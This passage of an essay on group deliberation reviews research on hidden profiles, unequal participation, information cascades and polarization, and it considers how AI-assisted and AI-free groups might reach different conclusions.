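Listing the facts would remove one obstacle to using what only a few members know. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. So researchers reading transcripts of AI-free groups should count how many unshared facts came up. Spending much of a discussion on shared facts may do little harm if the group also covers the unshared ones.

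The other obstacle is that people may hear a fact and give it too little weight. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) isolated this effect in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* by testing people individually instead of in groups. Participants read partial information about some job candidates, formed a preference, and then read a discussion transcript that included every fact. Most of those whose initial information had been misleading still failed to pick the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better evidence than facts that contradicted it.

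Schulz-Hardt and other researchers later saw a weakness in this design. Speakers in the transcript confirmed the facts they had in common, which makes those facts seem more accurate and relevant, so participants might have been responding to the confirmation rather than defending their first choice. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, some students received initial information that favoured a candidate whom neither of the other speakers preferred. If confirmation caused the effect, these students should have moved to the candidate the others favoured, and if people stick to their own first impressions, they should have stayed put. The second experiment presented the extra facts without any conversation. The bias towards first preferences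 persisted in both experiments. From a comparison with real groups, the researchers estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly.

Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine a fact more closely when it conflicts with what they believe, and so find more wrong with it, while they accept facts that fit without much checking. This needn't involve stubbornness, since it's often sensible to be more careful with surprising claims. In these experiments it leads people astray because their first preference was based on a selection of facts that should have counted for little once they had the rest.

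Repetition makes the problem worse, even when people have no preference to defend. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, had people listen alone to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good qualities and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. Listeners who heard each quality once rated D at about 60 out of 100 and B at about 46. Others heard a recording that repeated B's good qualities and D's bad ones in slightly different words, and they rated B at 56 and D at 55. A further group, told not to let repetitions affect their judgement, rated B at 60 and D at 55. In a second experiment, listeners who heard repetitions still rated D higher than B, but by 6 to 8 points instead of the 14 to 19 without repetition.

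A group can therefore discuss every fact and still choose wrongly, because it has heard some of them five times. Even if an AI facilitator drew out all six merits of A, the assisted group might discount them and choose B, just as the AI-free group did. An adviser that pressed the group to take A's merits seriously might help more, but this would be much harder to distinguish from steering.

### Members who say little

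Group members are not all equally likely to speak, because some keep quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. In *Group Judgments*, Sunstein gives two such reasons. People may defer to what others have already said because they assume the others know better, or they may fear disapproval. He cites the official investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which found that minority opinions had difficulty rising through NASA's hierarchy. He also cites a Senate report that accused the CIA of ignoring information its own employees held because it conflicted with the presumption that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

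In Stasser's formula, a quiet member mainly reduces the chance that the group hears what only she knows. Suppose two of the three members in the first example still mention each fact they know with probability 0.3, but the third does so with probability 0.1. The chance that a shared fact comes up falls only from 0.657 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.559, because the others can mention it. For each of the two facts only she knows, the chance falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

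*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) provides some of the best evidence on who speaks less and when. The researchers formed 94 five-person groups, each with zero to five women, and told each group to choose the "most just" principle for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling. The options included letting everyone keep their earnings, guaranteeing a minimum income and sharing everything equally. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long that person spoke, with 20% of the group's speaking time being an equal share.

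| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In five-person groups that decided by majority rule, a lone woman spoke for well under an equal share of the discussion, and the difference disappeared only when four of the members were women. Under unanimity, women in the minority spoke nearly as much as men, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers argue that a group that needs every vote has to listen to everyone. But unanimity also protects a lone man, who spoke for 29% of the discussion in groups with four women.

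Speaking time was closely related to influence. After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member. A lone woman never came top in a majority-rule group. When women were in the minority, a woman came top in 13% of the groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the combined effect of voting rule and gender mix on the influence gap. This estimate is less secure than the rest because they assigned people to groups at random but couldn't randomly assign speaking time.

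Women spoke less even when the researchers controlled for whether a person's initial preference matched the majority's, which suggests they weren't quiet just because others had already made their points. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, points to negative interruptions. In majority-rule groups with few women, negative interruptions of women outweighed positive ones, and both the women themselves and others then saw these women as less influential.

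The study's participants were all white and non-Hispanic, each combination of rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. They had also expected the gap to shrink steadily under majority rule as the number of women rose, but it was as large with three women as with one. Speaking time also doesn't directly measure lost information. The average discussion lasted about 25 minutes, so a lone woman under majority rule spoke for a little over three minutes and each man for about five and a half, but three minutes may be enough to say everything one knows about redistribution.

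Still, two groups that differ only in voting rule or gender mix can hear different things from the same people. If the AI-free groups vote by majority while an AI system guides the assisted groups towards a statement that everyone accepts, part of the gap may come from the decision rule. That part would have appeared without any AI if the organisers had changed only the rule.

### Do moral questions have hidden profiles?

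In the laboratory, the best option is the one with the most merits, because the researchers designed it that way. The question of whether humanity should settle other stars has no answer set in advance, and people can reasonably disagree about how much each consideration matters. One person may think that a single objection, such as that children born on the ships could never consent to the journey, outweighs six advantages. So if a group rejects the option with more points in its favour, that alone isn't evidence of a mistake.

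Sunstein still argues that if deliberation often fails on simple questions of fact, it will probably fail on disputed questions of value too, partly because many of those depend on facts. For example, it is difficult to take a position on the minimum wage without a view on what raising it would do. This is an inference rather than a finding, and it is stronger for some parts of the evidence than for others.

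There is a good case that these findings apply to moral questions when the problem is that nobody mentions a fact. Stasser's formula depends only on how many people know something and how likely they are to say it, so it applies equally to a moral consideration and a candidate's record. Stasser and Titus also chose a task with no agreed method for proving an answer correct. They call candidate A "best" only in the sense that most of the group's information supports him. This makes the task more like a moral question than a puzzle, although the students roughly agreed on what makes a good president.

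The evidence on discounting transfers less well. Participants in those experiments had formed their preferences a few minutes earlier, from information that the researchers had selected to mislead them. Someone who has thought about a moral question for years and isn't moved by a new argument against her view may be relying on many considerations she can't list on the spot, or she may be biased. Neither she nor an observer can easily tell which.

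The evidence on quiet members needs the least extrapolation, since Karpowitz and colleagues' groups were discussing justice. A member's silence may matter even more for moral questions than for factual ones, because what only one person knows about a moral question is often an experience. In a group discussing the settlement ships, one member may have grown up in a remote outpost that her parents chose and she didn't. People with unusual experiences are often in a minority in other ways too, so they may also speak least. The person with the lowest *p* in the formula would then be the one with considerations that nobody else could raise. This is a guess about how the two problems combine, and none of these experiments tested it.

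These findings don't show how common hidden profiles are. Stasser and Titus describe other ways of distributing the same facts, in which everyone already leans the right way and pooling the facts only strengthens that preference. The meta-analysis of 65 studies measures how badly groups do when researchers deliberately create a hidden profile. How much of a gap hidden profiles can explain depends on where the relevant facts come from. If organisers give all participants the same briefing, only what people know from their own lives can stay hidden, so hidden profiles are unlikely to explain a gap that depends on points from the briefing. They are a much more plausible explanation if the assisted groups changed their position after the AI asked a quiet member what she thought.

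## How can early speakers decide what a whole group concludes?

Some members stay quiet because they are shy or fear disapproval. Others listen to earlier speakers and sensibly conclude that their own view is probably wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes what happens when everyone reasons this way. In one example, a journal referee learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper she is reviewing. She can't judge its quality perfectly, so the rejections give her a reason to doubt her own good opinion of it. If she rejects it because of them, a fourth referee will see three rejections, although the third adds no information to the first two. This is an *informational cascade*, in which people do best by following those before them whatever they know themselves, so their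 choices stop revealing what they know.

### Two verdicts can settle the question

Suppose the members of a group must judge whether the farm on a settlement ship would feed its crew for a century. At first, yes and no are equally likely. Each member has privately studied a different test of the farm, and each test gives the right answer two times in three. The members speak in turn, say only "yes" or "no", and want to be right. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely goes with their own test.

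The first speaker reports what his test showed. If the second speaker's test agrees, she gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and she goes with her own result. Either way, everyone can work out both results from the two verdicts.

Now suppose both said yes and the third speaker's test result is no. He knows of two yes results and one no, all equally reliable. One yes cancels the no, which leaves a 2/3 chance that the answer is yes. So he should say yes, just as he would if his own result had been yes. The fourth speaker knows this and learns nothing from his verdict. She faces the same choice he did, so she says yes too, and so does everyone after her.

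If the first two speakers disagree, their tests cancel and the third speaker starts afresh. The question then stays open until the two members of some later pair agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The remaining 4/9 of the time they split, which only passes the decision to the next pair. The probability that the group ends in a wrong cascade is therefore

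(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

The size of the group doesn't appear in this formula. Extra members only make it more likely that some pair will have agreed, which happens in about 91% of groups of six and 98% of groups of ten. The risk of a wrong cascade does depend on the rule for undecided people. Bikhchandani and his colleagues have them toss a coin, which raises the risk to 2/7 because the second speaker's agreement is then weaker evidence of what her test showed. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both rules.

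The alternative is for members to report their test results, so that the last speaker can count them all.

| Members | Last speaker wrong, hearing only verdicts | Last speaker wrong, hearing every test result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 11 | 20% | 12% |
| 21 | 20% | 6% |
| 41 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 101 | 20% | 0.03% |

In a large group, the cascade wastes nearly everything the members know. In a group of five it wastes very little, because five tests of this quality are weak evidence even when everyone hears all the results. (A sixth member changes neither figure in the first row, since six tests can tie.) So if a small AI-free group reaches the wrong answer on a question like this, it's probably because its members happened to get misleading evidence, not because of a cascade.

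A cascade is also easy to break. However many people have joined it, their agreement rests on two tests, which together make the majority's answer four times as likely as the other. If everyone then learns of one more equally reliable test that points the other way, the odds fall to two to one. A member whose own test also disagrees is then undecided and reports that test's result, so the group starts learning again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions and mass movements can collapse suddenly.

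For the same reason, a single fact from an AI adviser could change a hundred people's minds. In a transcript this would look like excessive influence, but the adviser might be correcting a cascade.

An adviser that speaks first could do the reverse. Suppose the members know that its verdicts are right 70% of the time, slightly more often than their own tests. The first member whose test disagrees should side with the adviser because it is more reliable, and so should everyone after her. The group then always adopts the adviser's verdict and is right 70% of the time, whereas six people without an adviser would be right about 77% of the time.

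### People who hide their doubts

In a *reputational cascade*, people publicly go along with a view they privately doubt because they don't want others to think less of them. Each person who does so makes the majority look larger and makes it harder for the next person to disagree. In a 1999 article on how alarm about minor risks spreads, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein distinguished the two kinds of cascade and noted that they often occur together.

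Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the classic evidence that people will go along with earlier speakers even when they have little reason to think those speakers know better. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of his confederates had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants still gave the wrong one about a third of the time. They did so much less often when they could write their answers down privately.

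Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, added a similar incentive to the cascade game by rewarding people for conforming to one another's reports. They had in mind proceedings where people have a reason to make their reports match, and they observed substantial cascades.

Private answers from before and after the discussion can help distinguish informational cascades from reputational ones. A member in an informational cascade changes her mind, so her private answer afterwards agrees with the group's, while a member in a reputational cascade still disagrees in private. The two kinds of cascade also respond differently to new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that penalties for dissent produce a rigid conformity that small shocks can't break. A new test of the farm might therefore change every member's private opinion without changing anyone's public one. A chatbot that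 collected views in private would remove some of the pressure to conform, which is another way AI-assisted and AI-free deliberation could differ even if the AI gave no advice.

### How readily do people follow others?

The derivation assumes that everyone calculates correctly and trusts everyone else to do the same. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it in 1997 by having six people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each person first saw a private draw that pointed to the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed often, and some settled on the wrong urn. But Goeree and colleagues note that participants whose draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Participants whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it almost 5% of the time, which looks like carelessness.

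Goeree and colleagues ran the same kind of game with sequences of 20 or 40 people. In theory, a cascade should form in practically every sequence of that length and never break. When draws were right two times in three, only 8 of the 60 sequences of 40 people kept a single cascade going to the end. When draws were right five times in nine, none of 56 did. People who broke a cascade held a draw that contradicted it 84% of the time, so later players could treat the break as evidence. Cascades that reversed went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Real groups therefore learn more than the theory predicts, and probably fewer than one in five long sequences end up wrong.

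*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 of these experiments and found that people give others' choices too little weight. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, they usually didn't. The average participant contradicted her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. The third speaker in the farm example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so on this estimate the average person would be undecided at the step where a cascade begins.

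Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a weaker bias in their comment on Weizsäcker's paper, also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the participants knew the true figures. They used the true figures and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, and put the tipping point at odds of about 1.6 to 1. Participants followed others in 60% of the cases where that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and stuck to their own signal in 92% of the cases where that was better. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel also collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment, where the bias nearly disappeared.

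The lower tipping point fits Anderson and Holt's results better, since most of their participants followed the cascade. In both analyses, people don't follow others blindly. Someone who is reluctant to follow loses a little money but helps everyone who speaks later, because their choices keep revealing private information.

But these players were strangers guessing about urns, and each knew exactly how reliable the others' draws were. In a real group, the first speaker may be a professor or sound confident, and the others have to guess how much she knows. If they overrate her, they will follow her sooner than the theory predicts. The urn experiments therefore probably understate how far an early speaker can lead a group whose members differ in status.

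### Identical populations, different results

The best evidence that early choices can lead otherwise identical populations to different outcomes comes from an online music market often called Music Lab. Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, for their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

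In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among visitors who chose independently. The worlds also differed more in which songs became popular than random halves of the independent visitors did. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid.

The researchers used the independent visitors' choices to measure each song's appeal. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of the songs in the middle were the hardest to predict. If deliberation works similarly, groups will rarely endorse a terrible option or dismiss an excellent one, and luck will matter most when the options are close. They are probably close on questions that people still dispute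 after long reflection.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. Most songs gained or lost real popularity in line with the false figures, although the very best recovered in the long run. The distortion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. An AI summary that misreported how many members supported a view might have a similar effect on a group, even if it reported every argument accurately.

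Music is a matter of taste, and these participants never spoke to one another. Salganik and his colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, partly because their participants couldn't share opinions. But conversation might instead weaken it by giving people reasons to consider as well as numbers. So the experiment shows that populations drawn from the same source can diverge through social influence alone, but not how far deliberating groups will diverge.

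The farm example suggests how misleading a single AI-free group can be. If two groups of 41 people give only verdicts, each group is wrong 20% of the time, so they disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, though they differ only in the order in which the tests turned up. If the members of each group shared all their test results with one another, the two groups would disagree less than 3% of the time. Groups of five would disagree 35% of the time when members give only verdicts and 33% when they share all their results.

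So a researcher who compared one AI-free group with one assisted group would find a gap about a third of the time even if the AI had no effect. Making the groups larger wouldn't help unless they also shared what they knew, which is one reason a comparison needs many groups. Agreement between AI-free groups is more useful, because when two of the larger ones agree, they are right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for one group alone.

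Someone who studied only one group would have no warning of this. Salganik and his colleagues observe that the more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the more predictable the result looks in hindsight. A unanimous AI-free group may look very much as if it has found the answer, but a second group that was unanimous in the other direction would have looked just as convincing.

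### When does influence make a crowd more accurate?

The average of many people's independent estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing one another's estimates changes this effect. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, and had them answer each question five times. In some conditions the students saw the others' answers, or their average, between rounds. In those conditions, the students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group was no more accurate.

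Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2017. They put people into online networks where each person could see a few others' estimates and revise their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the average estimate became more accurate. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the average moved towards it, whether that made the average more or less accurate.

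An example shows why both can happen. Suppose the true figure is 100 and five people start with the estimates in the first row.

| What the five people do | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer independently | 100, 130, 160, 170, 190 | 150 |
| All move halfway to the average | 125, 140, 155, 160, 170 | 150 |
| The more accurate people move less | 100, 135, 155, 160, 170 | 144 |
| All move halfway to the person who said 100 | 100, 115, 130, 135, 145 | 125 |
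| All move halfway to the person who said 190 | 145, 160, 175, 180, 190 | 170 |

If everyone adjusts equally, the estimates converge and the average stays where it was. Lorenz and his colleagues saw roughly this pattern, and people may wrongly take the convergence as a reason for confidence. The average improves if the people who start closer to the truth adjust less, as Becker's participants tended to. If everyone follows one person, the group's accuracy depends on how accurate that person is.

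The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lorenz's students all had equal access to one another's answers, so Becker's theory would predict some improvement, but with so few students a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Becker's result depends on more accurate people being more stubborn, which is plausible for estimates, since people who know a subject have good reason to trust their own figure. On moral questions there may be no such link. Someone may refuse to budge because she has thought hard or because she is obstinate, and people with the most extreme views may well be the least willing to move.

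The first speaker in a meeting is in much the same position as the central person in Becker's network, because everyone hears her before giving their own view. An AI adviser that every member consults is in that position throughout the discussion.

### Giving reasons as well as verdicts

People in a deliberating group usually give reasons for their views, which ought to protect them from cascades. Suppose six members' tests of the farm come out, in speaking order, yes, yes, no, no, no and no. If members give only verdicts, all six say yes. If they also report their test results, the third speaker still says yes, since two of the three results she knows of are yes, but the others learn that hers was no. The fourth now knows of two results on each side, including her own, so she follows her own and says no. The fifth and sixth see a majority for no, and the group ends with the answer that most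 of its evidence supports.

Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms. People who can see earlier signals behave exactly like people who see only actions until a cascade would begin. After that, when signals are visible, each new one still adds to the shared information, and a long enough run of contrary signals reverses the group's behaviour. Bikhchandani and colleagues studied the case where people see only actions partly because actions may be more credible than words.

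Real discussions lie somewhere between the two cases. A member who has decided that the others are right has little reason to mention her contrary test. Stasser and Titus's students often left such facts out even when warned that others might know different things. The member may also defend the majority view with reasons she has just heard, which would sound to her listeners like independent support. Fiedler and colleagues found that people struggle to discount repetition even when told to.

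Some evidence is also hard to put into words. An engineer can report a test result, but a person who strongly feels that it would be wrong to send children on a journey they can't leave may be unable to explain why. She can vote on that feeling but can't offer the others a reason. After two confident speakers have argued for the ships, she may decide to set aside a feeling she can't defend. So even if a group discusses a moral question at length, it may lose much of what its members know, as it would if they shared only their verdicts.

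## When is a move to an extreme a mistake?

Sunstein points out that researchers in the polarization experiments measured extremity only against the scale they chose, not against any outside standard of what is reasonable. The same opinion can therefore be extreme on one question and moderate on another. Someone who thinks the settlement ships should leave in about two hundred years would mark 1 if asked whether they should leave within a generation, but would land near the middle of a scale from "now" to "never".

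A group can also become surer of its view without making a mistake. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, remark that nothing is wrong if people who tend to think the earth is round talk to one another and become more confident of it. Whether the move is a mistake depends on why the group moved.

### Five people who are each two-thirds sure

Suppose five people are discussing whether a ship's farm would feed its crew. At first, they all thought yes and no were equally likely. Each has since studied one piece of evidence that was twice as likely to turn up if the answer is yes as if it is no. So each now puts the odds of yes at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

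If the five pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if one is misleading the others are no more likely to be, the odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or 97%. After the discussion, all five people are much surer than any of them was before. This is justified, because staying at 67% would have meant that each of them ignored what the other four had found.

Now suppose that all five read the same article. They learn nothing new about the farm from one another, so the right answer stays at 67%. If they multiply the odds anyway, they count one article five times and reach 97%. The article misleads its readers one time in three, so about 33 of every 100 groups that reach 97% this way would be wrong, compared with 3 of every 100 that reach it with five separate pieces of evidence. Most real groups fall between these two cases.

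| Separate sources behind the five opinions | Odds the evidence supports | Confidence it supports | Confidence if members count five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 97% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 97% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 97% |

The calculation also depends on where people started. *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006) gives the general rule for combining independent beliefs, which is to take the odds that held before anyone had evidence and multiply them by the factor by which each member's evidence changed them. Suppose that four in five farms of this design have worked, so all five members of a group begin at 4 to 1 in favour. Each then runs a separate test that comes out badly and falls to 2 to 1. All five still think the farm will probably work, but together their results halve the odds five times,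 from 4 to 1 in favour to 8 to 1 against, which leaves an 11% chance that the farm works. The group can therefore start its discussion unanimously in favour and end it strongly against without any error in reasoning. If it had an AI adviser, an observer would very likely blame the adviser for the change.

### Can polarization be rational?

*On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) generalizes this. It models a group whose members want the same thing, have different information and pool it perfectly. An observer sees only what each member would have chosen alone and what the group chose. Sobel proves that essentially any finite record of this kind is consistent with rational decision-making, as long as nobody picks an option that would be a poor choice whatever the facts. One of his examples works like a lamp with five switches that is on whenever an even number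 of them are down. If five people can each see one switch, even four of them together can only guess whether the lamp is on, but all five together know for certain.

This means that before-and-after marks alone can't show that either an AI-free or an AI-assisted group made an error. But it establishes only that a rational group *could* have moved that way. Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, ask when such moves are likely, and find conditions under which the best decisions of well-informed groups vary more than those of individuals. Better information can justify a more extreme choice. In an example from Sobel's earlier paper, an investor who isn't sure that a risky asset beats a safe one should put only a little money in it, but if several investors compare notes and all have good news, they should put in a lot.

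A group can even go beyond its most extreme member, as some of the mock juries did. In an example from Glaeser and Sunstein, three people estimate a quantity that they all expect to be near 0. Their private information points to 0, 1 and 2, but each is so unsure of it that they move only a fifth of the way towards it, giving estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they pool the information, they can rely on it more, and the best joint estimate is 0.43.

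It is unclear whether real groups resemble those in Sobel's model. Sobel accepts that real groups may perform worse for reasons the model leaves out, and the hidden-profile experiments showed how badly groups can pool what they know. The model also assumes that members bring different evidence, but in laboratory experiments everyone usually reads the same case. Sobel answers that people interpret the same text differently, which works like having different information. This is partly fair, since a juror who has worked in a factory may see something in a company's safety record that the others miss. But if two jurors differ only because one is more easily outraged, comparing their views teaches them about each other and not about the company.

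Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that much pooling took place in Colorado, although their own rational model predicts the shifts there. The residents had heard the arguments about affirmative action and same-sex unions for years, and few knew enough about the climate to add anything. Glaeser and Sunstein conclude that people behave as "Credulous Bayesians", who update sensibly on what they hear but treat each opinion as if it were fresh and unbiased. They don't allow enough for the possibility that speakers share a source, come from an unrepresentative group, want approval or mean to mislead. This is a good habit for restaurant recommendations and a bad one for politics. In an older experiment they cite, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who first learned that four others agreed. (Some of the 58% may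 have been conforming in public without believing it.)

Adding credulous people to a group can make it less accurate. In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, if the truth varies about as widely as an article's errors do, someone who reads the article alone has half the average squared error of someone who hasn't read it. If five people read it and each treats the other four as independent evidence, their error rises to 72% of the non-reader's. In a very large group it approaches 100%, so members gain almost nothing from reading the article.

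### Shifts that people can see coming

The strongest philosophical objection to calling polarization rational is that people can often predict it. A member of the first group of five, who is 67% sure and about to hear from four people with separate evidence, doesn't know whether that evidence will raise or lower her confidence. She has a 14% chance of ending at 97% and a 27% chance of ending below 67%. The average of all her possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 67%, as standard probability theory requires. If she expected the discussion to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident before it starts.

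Polarization often breaks this rule. Someone joining a meeting of committed supporters of the ships can guess that she will leave keener on them, yet she doesn't become keener beforehand. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, criticizes earlier accounts for either overlooking people's ability to foresee their own polarization or attributing the polarization to irrationality. He proposes a rational explanation based on ambiguous evidence, which leaves people unsure how they should respond to it.

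Suppose you're 50% sure of a claim and about to hear an argument for it that is as likely to be good as bad. In one of Dorst's examples, a good argument is easy to recognise and raises your confidence to 58%. A bad one is harder to recognise and lowers it only to 48%, so on average you end up at 53%. It is sensible to listen, because either way you become more accurate about the argument, but if you listen to a hundred arguments for the same side you can expect to drift towards it. In his simulations, the opinions of two sets of agents who hear random arguments for opposite sides move steadily apart. The drift disappears for agents who look for flaws and always find them.

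*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes that rational updating can produce such a drift. One natural objection is that a person who knows she misses flaws in bad arguments should trust every argument that seems sound a little less. If she makes the right allowance, her average goes back to 50%. Dorst would answer that she can't be certain how large the allowance should be, because she can't be certain that she is responding rationally. That describes most people reasonably well, but it's less clear that this uncertainty justifies making no allowance at all.

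Dorst calls his model speculative and says it shows only that real polarization might be rational. Even if he's entirely right, people can polarize rationally and still reach a wrong conclusion. He admits that a series of steps can lead predictably away from the truth even when each looks like the best way to reach it, and that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally.

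In *The Philosophy of Group Polarization* (2021), Fernando Broncano-Berrocal and J. Adam Carter separate the group from its members more sharply. They argue that polarization is an intellectual vice rather than a bias, and that it belongs to the group as a whole rather than to the individuals. On this view, a group can reason badly even if you would find little to criticise in any one member.

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) asks whether there is any systematic reason to expect improvement from discussion that simply pushes a group further the way it was already leaning. In his later article he answers that the usual causes, a lopsided set of arguments and a wish to stand well with the group, give little ground for confidence. He says the result may be far worse than the median of the members' opinions before they talked, but he doesn't claim that it must be wrong. Sobel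 and Sunstein therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept that a group should trust its new position to the extent that its members contributed evidence that was new to the others and not selected to favour one side.

### The case for talking apart

Despite that kind of selection, Sunstein also defends letting like-minded people deliberate alone. People of low status often keep quiet in mixed company, so an enclave may be the only place where they can work out what they think. He thinks such discussion probably fuelled the movement against slavery and may also have helped feminism, environmentalism, religious conservatism and the movement for gay and lesbian rights. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) gives the civil rights movement as an example.

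In the 1990s the political theorist Jane Mansbridge made the related argument that people who lose political fights need protected places to develop their ideas, and should move back and forth between these and broader, more hostile settings where they can test them. In 2009 Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond argued that disempowered people should deliberate among themselves before they enter the wider debate, because inviting them in proportion to their numbers and setting fair rules doesn't make them equal once they are in the room.

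Some moral positions that now seem obvious were extreme when people first held them. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, most of them Quakers, wrote a protest against slavery, and the Quakers' yearly meeting declined to act on it. In 1776, after decades of argument among Quakers, the same meeting barred its members from owning slaves. Someone measuring how far the Quakers' views were from their neighbours' during that time would have seen a religious enclave becoming steadily more extreme.

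But the same process can have terrible results. Sunstein mentions the rise of Nazism, hate groups and cults, and thinks it is impossible to say in general whether enclaves will move in a good direction. He sees near-total isolation as the main danger, so he thinks people should be able to talk in enclaves but should also, at some point, exchange views with those who disagree.

A group with diverse views is not guaranteed to reach a good answer either. Sunstein imagines a discussion among all citizens, which would remove the distortions of a like-minded sample. He says the result might still be nothing to celebrate in a pervasively unjust society, because people could keep repeating weak arguments and rarely make good ones. Someone must also decide whom to include. Nobody thinks a discussion of affirmative action needs a defender of slavery, but excluding one means judging part of the question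 before the discussion starts. Sunstein replies that people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which one is right.

Suppose an AI-free group of people who grew up in remote outposts ends up firmly against the settlement ships, while mixed groups with AI advisers end up mildly in favour. The AI-free group may have talked itself into an extreme, or it may have been the only group in which anyone felt able to explain what such a childhood is like. The gap is the same size in both cases, so its size can't tell us which explanation is right.

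Enclaves are easier to defend for the arguments they produce than for their judgments about those arguments. If an outpost group arrives at a strong objection, that is valuable even if the objection turns out to be mistaken, because the other groups can now consider it without having to accept the outpost group's verdict.

### Signs of error when nobody knows the answer

When the correct answer isn't known, a researcher can still look at how a group reached its conclusion. Some features of that process suggest a mistake, though each can also occur without one.

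If a group would have reached the opposite conclusion had its members spoken in a different order, its conclusion depends on speaking order, which is not a reason for either side. This may mean only that the question is close, since almost anything can tip the result when the arguments are nearly balanced. But a group that understood this would report something near a tie. If it reports 6 out of 7 instead, it is overconfident, whichever side it chose.

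If a group's verdict depends on who happened to be in it, that is weaker evidence of a mistake. Different people know different things, and a group should follow the evidence it has. In the farm example of the last section, groups of five whose members shared every test result still disagreed with one another a third of the time. It would be more suspicious if two groups had the same facts and considerations and still finished far apart, particularly if each had followed its most senior member. Even then, the members may have had different values. So dependence on membership mainly shows that a group's verdict doesn't represent the population it came from, which is a reason not to use it as a standard even if nobody in the group reasoned badly.

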